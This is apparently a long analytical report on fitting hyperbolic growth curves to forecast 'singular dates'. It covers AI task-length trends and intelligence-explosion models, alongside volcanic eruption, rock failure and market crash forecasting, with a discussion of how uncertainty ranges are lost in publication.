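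Kwa and colleagues chose 167 hours for two reasons. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had argued that an AI able to outperform most experts who had a month for a task would surpass people at writing large programs, founding companies and making discoveries. A month is also roughly when new employees begin to be useful. These are sensible reasons to watch the one-month mark, but they are about jobs, and someone using a different argument would choose a different threshold. Each tenfold increase in the threshold adds 3.3 doublings, which take 10 months at the fastest of the three rates and 21 at the slowest.

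The required success rate matters as much as the task length. An AI coder that fails half of its month-long assignments would still need people to find and repair the failures. Opus 4.6's 80% horizon is 1 hour 10 minutes, which is 7.2 doublings short of a working month, compared with 3.8 for its 50% horizon. At 131 days per doubling, using the 80% horizon moves the date from June 2027 to September 2028. This assumes that the 80% horizon grows as fast as the 50% horizon. The two grew at nearly the same rate in METR's 2025 data, but apparently not in OpenAI's records.

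A forecaster also has to decide whose month of work defines the milestone. If contractors take 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers, a month of a maintainer's work corresponds to 835 to 3,000 hours on METR's scale. With the same doubling time and a 50% success rate, an AI would reach that level between April and December 2028.

Even a well-chosen task length may describe the job poorly, because success also depends on the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involved launching them, and 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models. An automated coder would have to do all of the coding, so its weakest area could delay the milestone long after its average performance had passed the chosen threshold.

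The threshold seems to matter less on a curve like the one in *AI 2027*, which assumes that each doubling of task length takes 8% less time than the one before. Raising the requirement from one working year to a hundred then adds only eight months, compared with 19 months if the doubling time stays at 89 days. A forecaster who accepts this curve can be vague about the threshold and still give a narrow range of dates, but the range is narrow only because of that assumption.

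## Automated research: from estimated returns to a date

The *AI 2027* forecasters had to choose what percentage less time each doubling of task length would take than the one before. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) get a similar percentage from data on how research effort turns into progress. They calculate that once AI does all the research that improves AI, progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half.

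### The feedback equation

The calculation starts from an equation that economists use for research in general:

dA/dt = A^(1−β)·E^λ

Here A is the quality of AI software and E is research effort, counted in researchers. The exponent λ (lambda) describes the returns to effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find as A rises. (It has nothing to do with the β in METR's success curve.)

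When people do the research, E grows only as fast as companies can hire. Under full automation the researchers are themselves copies of the software. If the software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many copies, so E = k·A for some constant k. Substituting this gives

dA/dt = c·A^(1 + λ − β), with c = k^λ.

This is the general equation for hyperbolic growth, with ε = λ − β. A singular date exists if λ is larger than β, that is, if the returns ratio r = λ/β is above 1. At r = 1 growth is exponential, and below 1 it slows down. Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, had used the same equation with ε set to 1.

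The step E = k·A is easy to justify if A measures how efficiently a model runs. But the existing estimates of r measure how efficiently developers can train a model of a given ability. More efficient training gives a company better AI researchers rather than more of them. Chan and colleagues assume that the effective number of researchers still rises in proportion to A, which they call a "potentially questionable" assumption.

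### Where r = 1.39 comes from

The values of λ and β come from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025). Ho and Whitfill counted the papers published each year in computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling, used the counts as a measure of research effort, and compared them with estimates of how fast software in each field had improved. Their central estimates of r lie between 1.2 and 1.9, and the highest is for language models. The 90% interval for language models runs from 1.069 to 3.212. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.727 to 2.094 and 0.380 to 2.708, both include values below 1.

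Chan and colleagues averaged the central estimates across the three fields and got λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. The ratio r is then 1.39 and the difference ε is 0.39.

A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high. It means that doubling the number of researchers multiplies progress by 2.6. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) describes the economic theory behind the equation, in which λ is at most 1 because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. A higher value could mean that researchers help each other a great deal, or that something other than the counted papers, such as growing computing power, produced part of the progress.

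### Nine doublings in 17 months

The percentage growth rate of A is c·A^0.39. Each doubling of A therefore multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.39, or 1.31, and the next doubling takes 1/1.31, or 0.76, times as long. For the first doubling, Chan and colleagues use 4.5 months, a recent estimate of how quickly software improvements alone double the efficiency of training. For progress to become ten times faster, A has to double log₂(10)/0.39 = 8.5 times. They round this up to nine and add up the series:

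4.5 × (1 − 0.76⁹)/(1 − 0.76) ≈ 17 months.

| Doubling | Length (months) | Months since the start | Software quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1st | 4.5 | 4.5 | 2 times |
| 3rd | 2.6 | 10.6 | 8 times |
| 5th | 1.5 | 14.1 | 32 times |
| 7th | 0.9 | 16.1 | 128 times |
| 9th | 0.5 | 17.3 | 512 times |
| All of them | | 19.0 | infinite |

After the ninth doubling, progress that takes a year at today's pace would take about five weeks. All later doublings together would take another seven weeks.

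Chan and colleagues write that models of this kind break down in the limit, because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware can only run so fast. They also expect r to fall below 1 eventually, as AI approaches physical limits, though nobody knows how much progress is possible before that. The 17-month figure holds only if r stays near 1.39 while software quality rises 512-fold, and the singular date would require r to stay above 1 forever.

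The 17 months begin when AI research is fully automated, and the calculation doesn't give a date for that. Chan and colleagues note that a tentative extrapolation of METR's recent trend suggests AI will complete research projects that take people months by mid-2028. If full automation came at the same time, the tenfold speed-up would arrive around the end of 2029 and the singular date early in 2030. But being able to complete such projects is not the same as being able to do all of a company's research, so these dates have the same threshold problem as the forecasts from task length.

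The result is also proportional to the length of the first doubling. Ho and Whitfill use a slower estimate of software progress in language models, with a doubling time of 7.6 months, which would lengthen the 19 months to 32. The separate values of λ and β matter too, because r determines whether there is a singular date and ε determines how soon it comes. If λ were 1 and r still 1.39, ε would be 0.28 and the 19 months would become 26.

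The equation gives absurd results if it is used to calculate the first doubling time. Chan and colleagues estimate that one company's chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, compared with the thousands that leading companies employ. A thousandfold increase in E with λ at 1.40 speeds up progress about 16,000-fold, so the first doubling would take 12 minutes. Ho and Whitfill point out that the equation has no limit on how much research can happen in parallel. Chan and colleagues avoid the problem by starting the series at today's pace, a cautious choice that makes the model's starting speed an assumption.

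### Improvements that arrive at random

Li, Gao and colleagues begin their October 2026 preprint, *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, with von Foerster's date, by then a month away, before turning to the calculation by Chan and colleagues. Roodman had added random shocks to a growth equation for world output, whereas Li and colleagues model progress as separate improvements that arrive at random times.

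In their model, each improvement multiplies software quality, A, by 1 + h, so h = 1 means that each improvement doubles it. The wait for the next improvement is random in the same way as the wait for the next click from a radioactive source, and its average shrinks in proportion to A^(−ε). When h = 1, the average waits are 4.5 months, 3.4 months, 2.6 months and so on, the same series that Chan and colleagues added up. Their 17 and 19 months are therefore averages of random totals.

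Adding randomness doesn't change the threshold of r = 1. If r is above 1, the average waits between improvements shrink fast enough to add up to a finite time, and the model reaches infinity with certainty. If r is 1 or less, the waits don't shrink, and the model never reaches infinity. This holds for improvements of any size, including sizes that vary at random. When r is above 1, bad luck can delay the singular date but not prevent it, because every improvement is positive, whereas shocks in Roodman's model could also push output down.

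The spread of dates depends on how large the improvements are. Li and colleagues held the average growth rate of the logarithm of A at the start fixed and varied h:

| Each improvement raises A by | Mean (months) | 5% point | 95% point | Chance within a year |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 16.7 | 15.5 | 17.9 | almost zero |
| 10% | 17.0 | 13.4 | 21.0 | 0.7% |
| 100% (a doubling) | 19.0 | 9.7 | 31.9 | 14% |
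| 900% (tenfold) | 25.2 | 6.9 | 57.0 | 20% |

The date is nearly fixed when progress comes from many small improvements, because they average out, but it depends heavily on chance when progress comes from a few large ones, even if r, ε and the starting pace are known exactly. If the improvements vary in size, the spread of possible dates is wider still for the same average date. Li and colleagues say that h has no direct empirical counterpart, so nobody can tell which row applies to AI research. They also state that their numbers illustrate theorems and are not forecasts of AI development.

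The mean in the first row is close to 16.65 months, the singular date of the continuous equation, rather than 19. The two dates differ because "doubling time" has two meanings. In the continuous version, 4.5 months is the doubling time implied by the growth rate at the first instant. Growth speeds up during the first doubling, so it takes only 3.9 months. If the first doubling takes the full 4.5 months, the continuous equation also gives 19 months.

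### A forecast that never gets relatively sharper

One might expect a forecast of the singular date to become more certain as the date approaches. In absolute terms it does. With doubling-sized improvements, the 90% range for the time remaining is 22 months wide at the start and 2 months wide after nine doublings. But the time remaining has shrunk by the same factor:

| | Mean time remaining | 5% point | 95% point |
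| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| At the start | 19.0 months | 9.7 months | 31.9 months |
| After nine doublings | 1.7 months | 0.85 months | 2.8 months |

In both rows the 95% point is 3.3 times the 5% point, because every improvement shortens all later waits by the same factor. After nine doublings, the remaining process is the same as the whole process, only faster. The next wait always makes up 24% of the expected time remaining, and nothing that has already happened helps predict it.

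Under the model, the forecast date moves constantly, even if the forecaster has made no mistake. Until an improvement arrives, the expected time remaining stays the same, so the date moves one day later every day. When an improvement arrives, the date jumps earlier, by 4.5 months for the first one.

Li and colleagues also calculate when preparation would have to begin. A government that needs 12 months to put a safeguard in place, and wants a 95% chance of finishing before the singular date, has to start while the expected doubling time is still at least 5.6 months. The calculation by Chan and colleagues starts with a doubling time of 4.5 months, so on these assumptions the government would have to begin before full automation.

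### Why the average wait is infinite

So far r has been known. When it isn't, the possible dates spread out much further, because the time to the singular date is inversely proportional to r − 1. With β at 1.01 and the starting growth rate unchanged, the continuous equation gives about 6.4/(r − 1) months:

| r | Time to the singular date |
| --- | --- |
| 2 | 6 months |
| 1.39 | 17 months |
| 1.2 | 32 months |
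| 1.1 | 5.4 years |
| 1.05 | 11 years |
| 1.01 | 54 years |
| 1 or less | never |

Li and colleagues fitted a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to one of Ho and Whitfill's intervals for r, 0.727 to 2.094. This gives a 74% probability that r is above 1. Among those cases, the median wait is 17.3 months, with a 15% chance of waiting more than five years and a 7.4% chance of waiting more than ten. Counting the other 26% of cases, which have no singular date, as infinitely long waits raises the median to about 27 months.

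For long waits, the chance of waiting longer than t months is roughly 8.7/t, so a wait of more than ten years is about half as likely as a wait of more than five. This is because r is about twice as likely to fall between 1 and 1.02 as between 1 and 1.01. Waits of 10 to 20 years add about six months to the average. Waits of 20 to 40 years are half as likely but twice as long, so they add another six months, and so does every further doubling. The average is therefore infinite, even though every wait is finite.

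Any smooth distribution with positive density at r = 1, not only the log-normal, gives an infinite average. Randomness in the timing of improvements has a much smaller effect. If r is known to be 1.39 and each improvement is a doubling, the chance of waiting more than five years is about one in 7,000.

The infinite average depends on waits of centuries, over which the model assumes that computing power never grows and the equation never changes. Like an infinite population, it is not a prediction about the world. An infinite average is also useless as a summary of a forecast like this. The median and the chances of long waits are still informative, but they depend heavily on which field supplies the interval. The interval for language models, treated in the same way, gives a median of 7 months and a 3% chance of waiting more than five years.

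### Is r really above 1?

All three of Ho and Whitfill's central estimates are above 1, and so is the whole 90% interval for language models, the field closest to today's AI systems. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) had also concluded that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. The true values could be higher, because most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, such as better tools. Chan and colleagues add that one genius may achieve what any number of mediocre researchers can't. If so, making AI researchers smarter would help more than the equation implies.

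The main reason for doubt is that computing power, which researchers need for experiments, grew rapidly during the years the estimates cover. Some software improvements are only useful in large models. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when developers train with a lot of computing power and fairly small ones when they don't. Part of the progress the estimates attribute to researchers may therefore be due to bigger computers. In a software explosion, the number of AI researchers would soar while the number of chips stayed roughly constant.

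Ho and Whitfill tried to include computing power in a second estimate, based on OpenAI from 2022 to 2025. If software progress is steady, r is the growth rate of software quality divided by the growth rate of research inputs. They put growth in software quality at 1.1 a year (in natural logarithms), growth in computing power at 1.3 and growth in staff at 0.85, and they give computing power two-thirds of the weight. This makes r

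1.1/(0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) = 0.96,

just below the threshold. With the 4.5-month doubling time that Chan and colleagues use, software quality grows by 1.85 a year and r is 1.6. So the choice between two published rates of software progress is enough to decide whether the model has a singular date.

The inputs are also uncertain. Language models depend on academic research and on ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which came from computer vision. A count of OpenAI's staff and chips misses both. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company inputs, so including them would raise r.

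The weight on computing power is a bigger problem for the forecast. If computing power carries two-thirds of the weight and stays fixed, more AI researchers contribute only through the remaining third. Ho and Whitfill calculate that r must then be divided by three, which brings all their central estimates below 1, with the highest falling from 1.9 to about 0.6.

This correction still assumes that enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of chips. If they can't, research effort has a ceiling. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* gives an example in which progress depends moderately strongly on both researchers and chips, and an unlimited supply of superintelligent AIs would make software progress only about 30 times faster. Any ceiling removes the singular date, because effort stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find. But a thirtyfold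 speed-up is more than the tenfold one in the 17-month calculation, so the change could still be large even with such a bottleneck.

The best attempt to measure the bottleneck, Whitfill and Wu's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), is inconclusive. It fitted two versions of the relationship between researchers and computing power to data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Chan and colleagues take the results to mean that a software explosion remains possible if small experiments can show what will work in large models, but is impossible if useful experiments have to grow along with the largest training runs. Researchers already extrapolate from small models to large ones, but nobody knows how far this can replace large experiments.

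An r above 1 is therefore plausible but far from established. The estimates come from a period in which researchers and computing power grew together, but the forecast depends on the value of r when only the number of researchers grows. More data from the same period would narrow the intervals without revealing that value. Ho and Whitfill instead suggest experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how much they discover.

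### How many improvements would reveal an acceleration?

One could also wait and see whether progress speeds up. Li and colleagues calculated how long an ideal observer who sees every improvement as it arrives would need to wait. The observer knows the starting pace and must decide whether improvements keep arriving at a constant average rate (r = 1) or the rate rises by a known factor with each improvement (r = 1.39). The observer decides once, after a fixed number of improvements, and may be wrong at most 5% of the time in either case.

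The first few waits say very little. With doubling-sized improvements, the second wait averages 4.5 months under steady progress and 3.4 months under acceleration, but a single random wait can easily be three times its average or a tenth of it. Later waits say much more, because the gap between the two possibilities keeps growing. The total evidence increases with roughly the cube of the number of improvements. The number needed is about 3.2/ℓ^(2/3), where ℓ = ε·ln(1 + h) is the rise in the logarithm of the rate with each improvement. This formula works best for small improvements, and the table shows the exact results:

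| Each improvement raises A by | Improvements needed | Average time to the decision | Average time left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 130 | 6.6 months | 10.1 months |
| 10% | 30 | 11.4 months | 5.6 months |
| 100% | 9 | 17.3 months | 1.7 months |
| 900% | 5 | 24.9 months | 8 days |

If each improvement is a doubling, the observer needs nine of them to decide, and by then progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start. With small improvements, the observer decides while more than half of the expected time is left.

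Real observers would know less. If they don't know the starting pace, they would probably need about 1.6 times as many improvements, though Li and colleagues have not proved this. If they don't know how strong the acceleration might be, no fixed number is enough, because a very weak acceleration looks just like steady progress. They also wouldn't know when to start counting.

It is also unclear what counts as an improvement. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts by an AI model and withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. Li and colleagues use this to illustrate the difference between producing a result and checking it. In AI research, outsiders mostly see new models and test scores. Companies can also see things like how much work their AI agents do, and might detect an acceleration sooner from such records than from the timing of improvements alone.

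### A delay removes the singular date

In the equation so far, a better AI speeds up research at the instant someone discovers the improvement. In practice, a company has to build the improvement into a model and deploy it first. Li and colleagues add a fixed delay D, so that today's research effort depends on the software quality of D months ago:

dA/dt = c·A(t)^(1−β)·(k·A(t − D))^λ

If B stands for A^β, this simplifies to

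dB/dt = C·B(t − D)^r,

where C is a constant. The speed of growth now depends only on an earlier value of B. Suppose D is three months. During the first three months, the right-hand side uses values from before the start. Those are finite, so B grows at a finite speed and is still finite after three months. During the next three months, the right-hand side uses the values from the first three, which are also finite. The same argument applies to every later period, so B never becomes infinite, whatever the value of r and however short the delay.

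Growth is still extremely fast if r is above 1. In the long run, the logarithm of A is multiplied by r every period of length D. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, the logarithm doubles about every 6.4 months, so a system that had improved a millionfold would have improved a trillionfold about half a year later. No physical process could keep growing this fast, so the delayed model also becomes unrealistic at some point, even though it has no singular date.

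The delay also slows progress in the earlier months. With the same starting rate and no progress before the start, software quality grows about tenfold in the time that the model without a delay takes to reach infinity. A 512-fold improvement takes about 31 months instead of 15. If a company diverted a constant half of its AI researchers to other work, such as safety, the time to the singular date would be 2.6 times as long, but the date would still exist.

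Ord reaches a more general conclusion by considering how long each round of the feedback loop takes, from one AI system to the better one it helps build. As with the gaps between milestones, a singular date requires rounds that shrink towards zero quickly enough to add up to a finite time. Rounds of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on shrink too slowly. Ord considers it highly unlikely that the time per round could get arbitrarily close to zero, so he treats growth that is faster than exponential but never infinite as the normal case.

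Doubling times can shrink towards zero while A stays finite at every date. This would happen if a company released a new model every three months and each release multiplied A by the square of the previous factor. Chan and colleagues' series consists of doubling times, so it can't show whether the loop itself gets fast enough for A to become infinite at a finite date.

The largest training runs now take three months or more, according to Chan and colleagues. In their series, every doubling from the third onwards is shorter than that, and the ninth takes 16 days. The series can only continue if companies stop waiting for a new training run before using an improvement. They could improve an existing model after its initial training or run it more efficiently, and more efficient methods could also shorten training runs. It is unknown how far any of this can go. The proof by Li and colleagues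 also assumes that every improvement in the AI workforce is subject to the delay. If some improvements take effect almost immediately, their result no longer applies, but Ord's argument still rules out a singular date as long as there is some minimum delay.

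## How forecasters deal with the limits of a fitted date

Volcanologists fit the hyperbolic equation to earthquakes and usually find out within days or months whether the fitted date was right. Rock physicists find out sooner, because they can load a piece of sandstone until it breaks. Their results show how accurate a singular date can be when the equation is roughly right and the data are plentiful.

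### The failure forecast method

In 1988 the volcanologist Barry Voight proposed that warning signals before an eruption, such as earthquakes per day, speed up according to

dR/dt = K·R^α.

Here R is the rate of the signal, and K and α are constants. This is the growth equation used for population and output, with α equal to 1 + ε. If α is above 1, the solution is

R = k/(t_f − t)^p, with p = 1/(α − 1).

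The rate becomes infinite at t_f, which volcanologists treat as the likely time of the eruption. The straight-line test works when the exponent p is close to 1, as it often is. A forecaster plots one divided by the rate and reads off the date where the line reaches zero. Volcanologists call this the failure forecast method. Bellina and colleagues did the same with the gaps between milestones.

*Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes* (2018) notes that volcanologists have applied the method widely, but mostly after the eruption. In *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*, Bell, Naylor and colleagues (2011) tested it on 200 simulated records of rock deformation that followed the equation except for a little measurement noise. Each rock failed on day 1,000. During the last third of the record, the straight line gave too early a date in every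 simulation, even with data right up to the failure.

Least squares assumes that the scatter around the line is bell-shaped and equally wide everywhere, and taking the inverse destroys both properties. If a forecaster expects ten earthquakes in an early period, the actual count will typically be between 7 and 13, so its inverse will be between 0.14 and 0.08. The true value is 0.10, so the upward errors are larger than the downward ones. In a later period with 100 expected earthquakes, the scatter in the inverse is about 30 times smaller. The quiet early periods therefore have the most influence on the fitted line, and their upward errors make it too steep, so it reaches zero too soon.

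Bell and colleagues instead leave the counts as they are. They write the rate as (a + b·t)^(−p), use maximum likelihood to find the a and b that make the counts most probable, and get the date from −a/b. In 1,000 simulated sequences, this removed nearly all of the bias and greatly reduced the spread. It also did better than the straight-line fit on real data from sandstone and from Mount Etna before its 1989 eruption. Both methods gave dates that were too early for Etna, but the straight-line fit often gave a date before the day of the forecast.

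### How late the date becomes usable

Even a likelihood fit needs data from close to the end. *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes* (2013) simulated the best case, in which the equation is exactly right and only random timing causes errors. In its example, earthquakes build up for 500 days. With 25 days left, 10% of forecasts were wrong by more than 8 days if the forecaster knew the exponent p, and by more than 18 days if not. Real sequences also departed from the equation, especially near the eruption, which made the errors larger.

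One of the best real examples is the July 2013 explosion of Tungurahua, a volcano in Ecuador, which followed 24 hours of accelerating earthquakes. In *Volcanic eruption forecasts from accelerating rates of drumbeat long-period earthquakes* (2018), Bell, Naylor and colleagues identified 960 of these earthquakes and reconstructed what a forecaster would have predicted at each stage. The predicted time was stable until 90% of the sequence had passed, and it was about one hour late, within the stated error. The forecast then got worse because the earthquakes came so close together that their signals merged, and the undetected events pushed the predicted time later.

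The earthquakes at Tungurahua came from a single source that slipped repeatedly, whereas the equation is usually explained by cracks spreading through a large volume of rock. So the forecast was nearly right even though the standard explanation was probably wrong.

Some forecasters issue alarms instead of predicting a date. Grasso and Zaliapin (2004), in *Predictability of volcano eruption*, issued five-day alarms based on a volcano's earthquake rate averaged over five days. Their best rule caught 65% of eruptions with alarms active less than 20% of the time. Random alarms covering the same share of the time would have caught about 20%. The rule had many false alarms, but it shows that earthquake rates can help forecast eruptions without being extrapolated to infinity.

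### Crash dates

The physicist Didier Sornette, who worked with Johansen on the population forecast described above, has used singular dates to forecast stock-market crashes. His curve, the log-periodic power law, has seven constants and adds oscillations that get faster as the date approaches.

Brée, Challet and Peirano (2010), in *Prediction accuracy and sloppiness of log-periodic functions*, tested whether this curve can recover a date that really exists. They chose the 1987 crash of Hong Kong's Hang Seng index because the curve fits it better than it fits other crashes. They then added realistic noise to the fitted curve to generate 1,000 artificial price series, and estimated the date in each as more data came in.

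The average estimate settled on the true date about 60 trading days ahead. But a real forecaster has only one series, and in a single series the typical error was about half of the time remaining. The 95% range therefore ran from the day of the forecast to twice the time remaining. (Brée and colleagues also give an 80% range of one third of the remaining time either way. A normal distribution with that typical error would make it almost two thirds.)

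The date is so uncertain because other constants can compensate for a change in it. If the date and the phase of the oscillations move together, the curve fits the past almost as well as before. *Significance of log-periodic precursors to financial crashes*, a defence of the method, had conceded that the date from a plain power law is very sensitive to noise, but argued that the oscillations let the fit "lock-in" on the right date. When Brée and colleagues removed the oscillations from a fit to real data, the date became only slightly less precise, so the oscillations don't seem to help much.

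Brée and colleagues also checked a claim by the curve's supporters that five bubbles they had identified in the US S&P 500 index between 1950 and 2008 all preceded well-known crashes. If a crash is a fall of more than 15% within 12 weeks, there were 12 crashes in that period, and only two of them were among the five. Another definition would give a different score, so a forecaster has to choose the definition before looking at the results.

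### Checking a date before its year arrives

Most of the forecasts for this century can't be scored yet, but a forecaster can still test how fragile they are. The simplest check is to refit the curve, removing the last observations one at a time. The table shows the results for the last eight gaps in the Modis–Kurzweil list, from agriculture to the internet. The calculation is this report's own illustration and assumes that each gap is a fixed share of the time remaining, multiplied by a random factor.

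| Last milestone included | Fitted singular date | Forecast of the next milestone | Next milestone in the list |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1775 | about 2100 | 1936 | 1900 |
| 1900 | 2026 | 1965 | 1950 |
| 1950 | 1998 | 1976 | 1995 |
| 1995 | 2027 | 2011 | 2023, if AI counts |

The singular date moves by about a century as the last three milestones are added to the fit, but it would look very stable to someone who saw only the 1900 and 1995 rows.

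The right-hand columns are a small hindcast, like those for technology costs. The hyperbola's forecasts can be compared with a simple rule that assumes the next gap between milestones will equal the last one. That rule gives 2089 for the milestone of 1900 and 2025 for the one of 1950, both far worse than the hyperbola's forecasts. For the milestone of 1995 it gives 2000, which is much better than the hyperbola's forecast. Three or four forecasts can't settle which rule to use now, and the test favors the hyperbola because Modis chose the older milestones with hindsight.

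Refitting shows that a date is unstable, but it doesn't give a valid error range. Brée and colleagues criticise crash forecasters for moving the start and end of their data and treating the resulting spread of dates as a probability distribution. A likelihood gives a better range:

1. Pick a candidate singular date and fit the other constants as well as possible.
2. Record how probable the data are with those constants.
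3. Repeat for other dates, and keep every date under which the data are at least 15% as probable as under the best one.

The dates that remain form an approximate 95% interval. For the eight gaps in the table, it runs from 2004 to 2059, and correcting for the small sample widens it to about 1999 to 2069. Korotayev's R² of 0.999 does not show how wide this range is. Even this interval assumes that the hyperbola is the right equation.

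To allow for that, a forecaster can fit rival equations and weight them. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, used the Bayesian information criterion,

BIC = −2·ln L + P·ln n,

where L is the likelihood, P the number of constants and n the number of observations. A lower value is better. If two equations start out equally plausible, a difference of Δ gives odds of about e^(Δ/2) in favour of the lower one.

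The criterion needs a lot of data to be reliable. Bell and colleagues simulated sequences that either grew exponentially or had a singular date. The criterion picked the right equation 99% of the time with 1,000 events, 90% with 100 and 70% with 20. The lists of great milestones contain between 20 and 28 events.

It also needs data from near the singular date. In another simulation, Bell and colleagues had the eruption come 20 days before the singular date and fitted both equations as if the eruption marked the end. The exponential then looked 1.6 times as likely, even though the data came from a curve with a singular date. A forecaster who used those odds would put 62% on the exponential and only 38% on there being a singular date.

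On real volcanoes, Bell and colleagues found that the power law was clearly the better model for Etna in 1989, while the exponential was better for Mauna Loa in 1984 and for two underground movements of magma at Kilauea. They made these comparisons knowing the eruption times, which a forecaster would not know. For AI systems, Jin and colleagues found a near-tie, which would split the weight about 54 to 46 between a curve that levels off and one that becomes infinite.

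### Forecasting a level

A forecaster can predict when a quantity will reach a stated level rather than when it will become infinite. Scientists at Axial Seamount, an underwater volcano about 500 km off Oregon, have publicly made such forecasts for years. Magma slowly lifts the seafloor there, and the volcano seems to erupt each time the seafloor reaches a similar height. The method worked for the 2015 eruption, which the scientists forecast about seven months ahead, to within a one-year window.

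It has worked less well since. *Blog to chronicle eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount* (Chadwick and Nooner, 2025) shows how the forecast date moved with the rate of uplift. Uplift had almost stopped in August 2023. By June 2024 it had resumed, and at recent rates the volcano would reach its 2015 level between January and June 2025. A month later, faster uplift brought this forward to between November 2024 and January 2025, and Chadwick forecast an eruption before the end of 2025. Uplift then slowed a little, and the volcano did not erupt that year (Science News, *An underwater volcano off Oregon didn’t erupt in 2025 after all*). Acknowledging that he was "moving the goal posts again", Chadwick (2026) changed the forecast to the end of 2026.

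How high the seafloor has to rise was as uncertain as the rate, so Oregon State University also publishes a date for a level 20 cm higher. In June 2024, that date was two to three years later, between December 2026 and June 2028.

Chadwick and Nooner separate the question of whether the volcano erupts at a repeatable level from the question of when it will reach that level. A single date doesn't show this distinction, but they could be right about the level and still get the date wrong. The same distinction applies to AI forecasts, because METR's trend could be right and the chosen threshold wrong.

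Sornette is now testing his singular-date method on the same volcano. In *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment*, Lei, Sornette and colleagues (2025) combine several of the checks described above. They fit the log-periodic curve to uplift and earthquakes separately, calculate a range for the date in three ways, including one based on the likelihood, and repeat the fit with the end of the data moved back. If the fitted exponent implies that the curve doesn't approach infinity, they conclude that the method can't give a date yet.

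They also seal each forecast by keeping the document private and publishing its digital fingerprint, a string of characters that would change if anyone edited the file. After the next eruption, they will release every forecast, including the failures. *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* listed twelve sealed forecasts by 8 November 2026.

This is a much stronger test than the earlier fits to 109 landslides, eruptions and similar events, which the team made knowing the outcomes. However, Lei and colleagues plan to define a successful forecast only after they open the documents, so they could choose a definition that favours their forecasts. A single eruption will also provide only one outcome, however many forecasts precede it.

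### What the forecasters did

The table compares one main forecast from each of the seven cases. The third column counts from publication, except for technology costs.

| Forecast | Checks and ranges | How far ahead | Meaning of the singular date |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Von Foerster and colleagues, population | Error range; test on earlier rulers | 66 years | "Doomsday", meant partly as a warning |
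| Korotayev, milestones | Comparison of two lists | 11 years | Sign of a slowdown |
| Bellina and colleagues, milestones in steps | Error range; advice to refit after each milestone | 33 years | By-product of continuous time |
| Roodman, world output | Likelihood fit; refits with altered and shortened data; each observation tested against earlier ones | 27 years | Sign of instability |
| Farmer and Lafond, technology costs | Thousands of hindcasts; range that widens with time | Up to 20 years | None, because they forecast a cost |
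| Kwa and colleagues, AI task length | Stated level; error range; comparison with other tasks and periods | 4 years | None, because they forecast a level |
| Chan and colleagues, automated research | Stated level; discussion of limits | 17 months after full automation, which has no date | Point beyond which the model fails |

Roodman tested his singular date most thoroughly, and his refits showed that its main weakness was its sensitivity to the last two decades of data. Von Foerster and colleagues and Korotayev ran weaker tests, for the reasons given above.

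The last column matters for whether a forecast can be proved wrong. Kwa and colleagues will be wrong if no model completes month-long tasks by the early 2030s. If a singular date only marks where an equation stops being valid, nothing that happens that year can contradict it. This reading is usually the most defensible, but it means the date is not a forecast. Korotayev's slowdown can be tested in principle, but he expects it to start decades before the singular date, so his forecast doesn't require a change in 2029 itself, and such a change wouldn't be enough to confirm it.

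### How caveats get lost

Von Foerster and colleagues dropped their own error range when they put a Friday in the title.

The same thing happened in press coverage of the forecasts for Axial Seamount. In October 2024 Chadwick wrote that an eruption did not seem imminent but that the volcano could not keep inflating forever. In January 2025 he found a Popular Mechanics story with the subtitle "Experts say an eruption between now and the end of 2025 is inevitable." He suspected that the writer had misread his October post, and replied that "it is all very uncertain". He and Nooner found that reporters who spoke to them generally got the facts right, while those who didn't made errors that spread to other stories.

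Chadwick, like journalists, dropped the uncertainty from the forecast. He had described an eruption by the end of 2025 as likely, but his later slides say that Axial "will erupt before the end of 2026". A range is easier to keep if it is part of the forecast, for example "a 50% chance by 2027 and 80% by 2032", because there is no single date to quote.

### Whether to publish a date at all

The strongest reason to publish a forecast is that other people can check it. Lei and colleagues point out that researchers who fit a curve after the event can adjust the model, often without noticing, until it works. Chadwick and Nooner kept publishing even though every forecast since 2015 had failed, because they considered it more honest than explaining an eruption afterwards. The failed forecasts showed that the rate of uplift was too variable for long extrapolations.

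Planners also need dates, because they have to decide when to start preparing. Without a forecast, they would still have to make that decision, but with less information. Probabilities by year are more useful to them than a central date, because they may need to act on a 10% chance of an early arrival.

A published date can mislead people more than it informs them. Readers may trust a calculated year more than an expert's guess, even when both rest on the same assumption. Repeated revisions, like those of the AI Futures Project, can also make a forecaster look unreliable even when the new dates are reasonable responses to new data. After several missed dates, people may ignore a correct warning.

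Sealed forecasts avoid publicity and keep the forecaster accountable, but planners can't see them in time to use them. In most cases, a public forecast seems better if it states the level being forecast, gives probabilities by year and defines what counts as a miss. But if the only result is a singular date, and refits move it by decades, the forecaster should leave out the year and publish the current growth rate and the evidence of acceleration.

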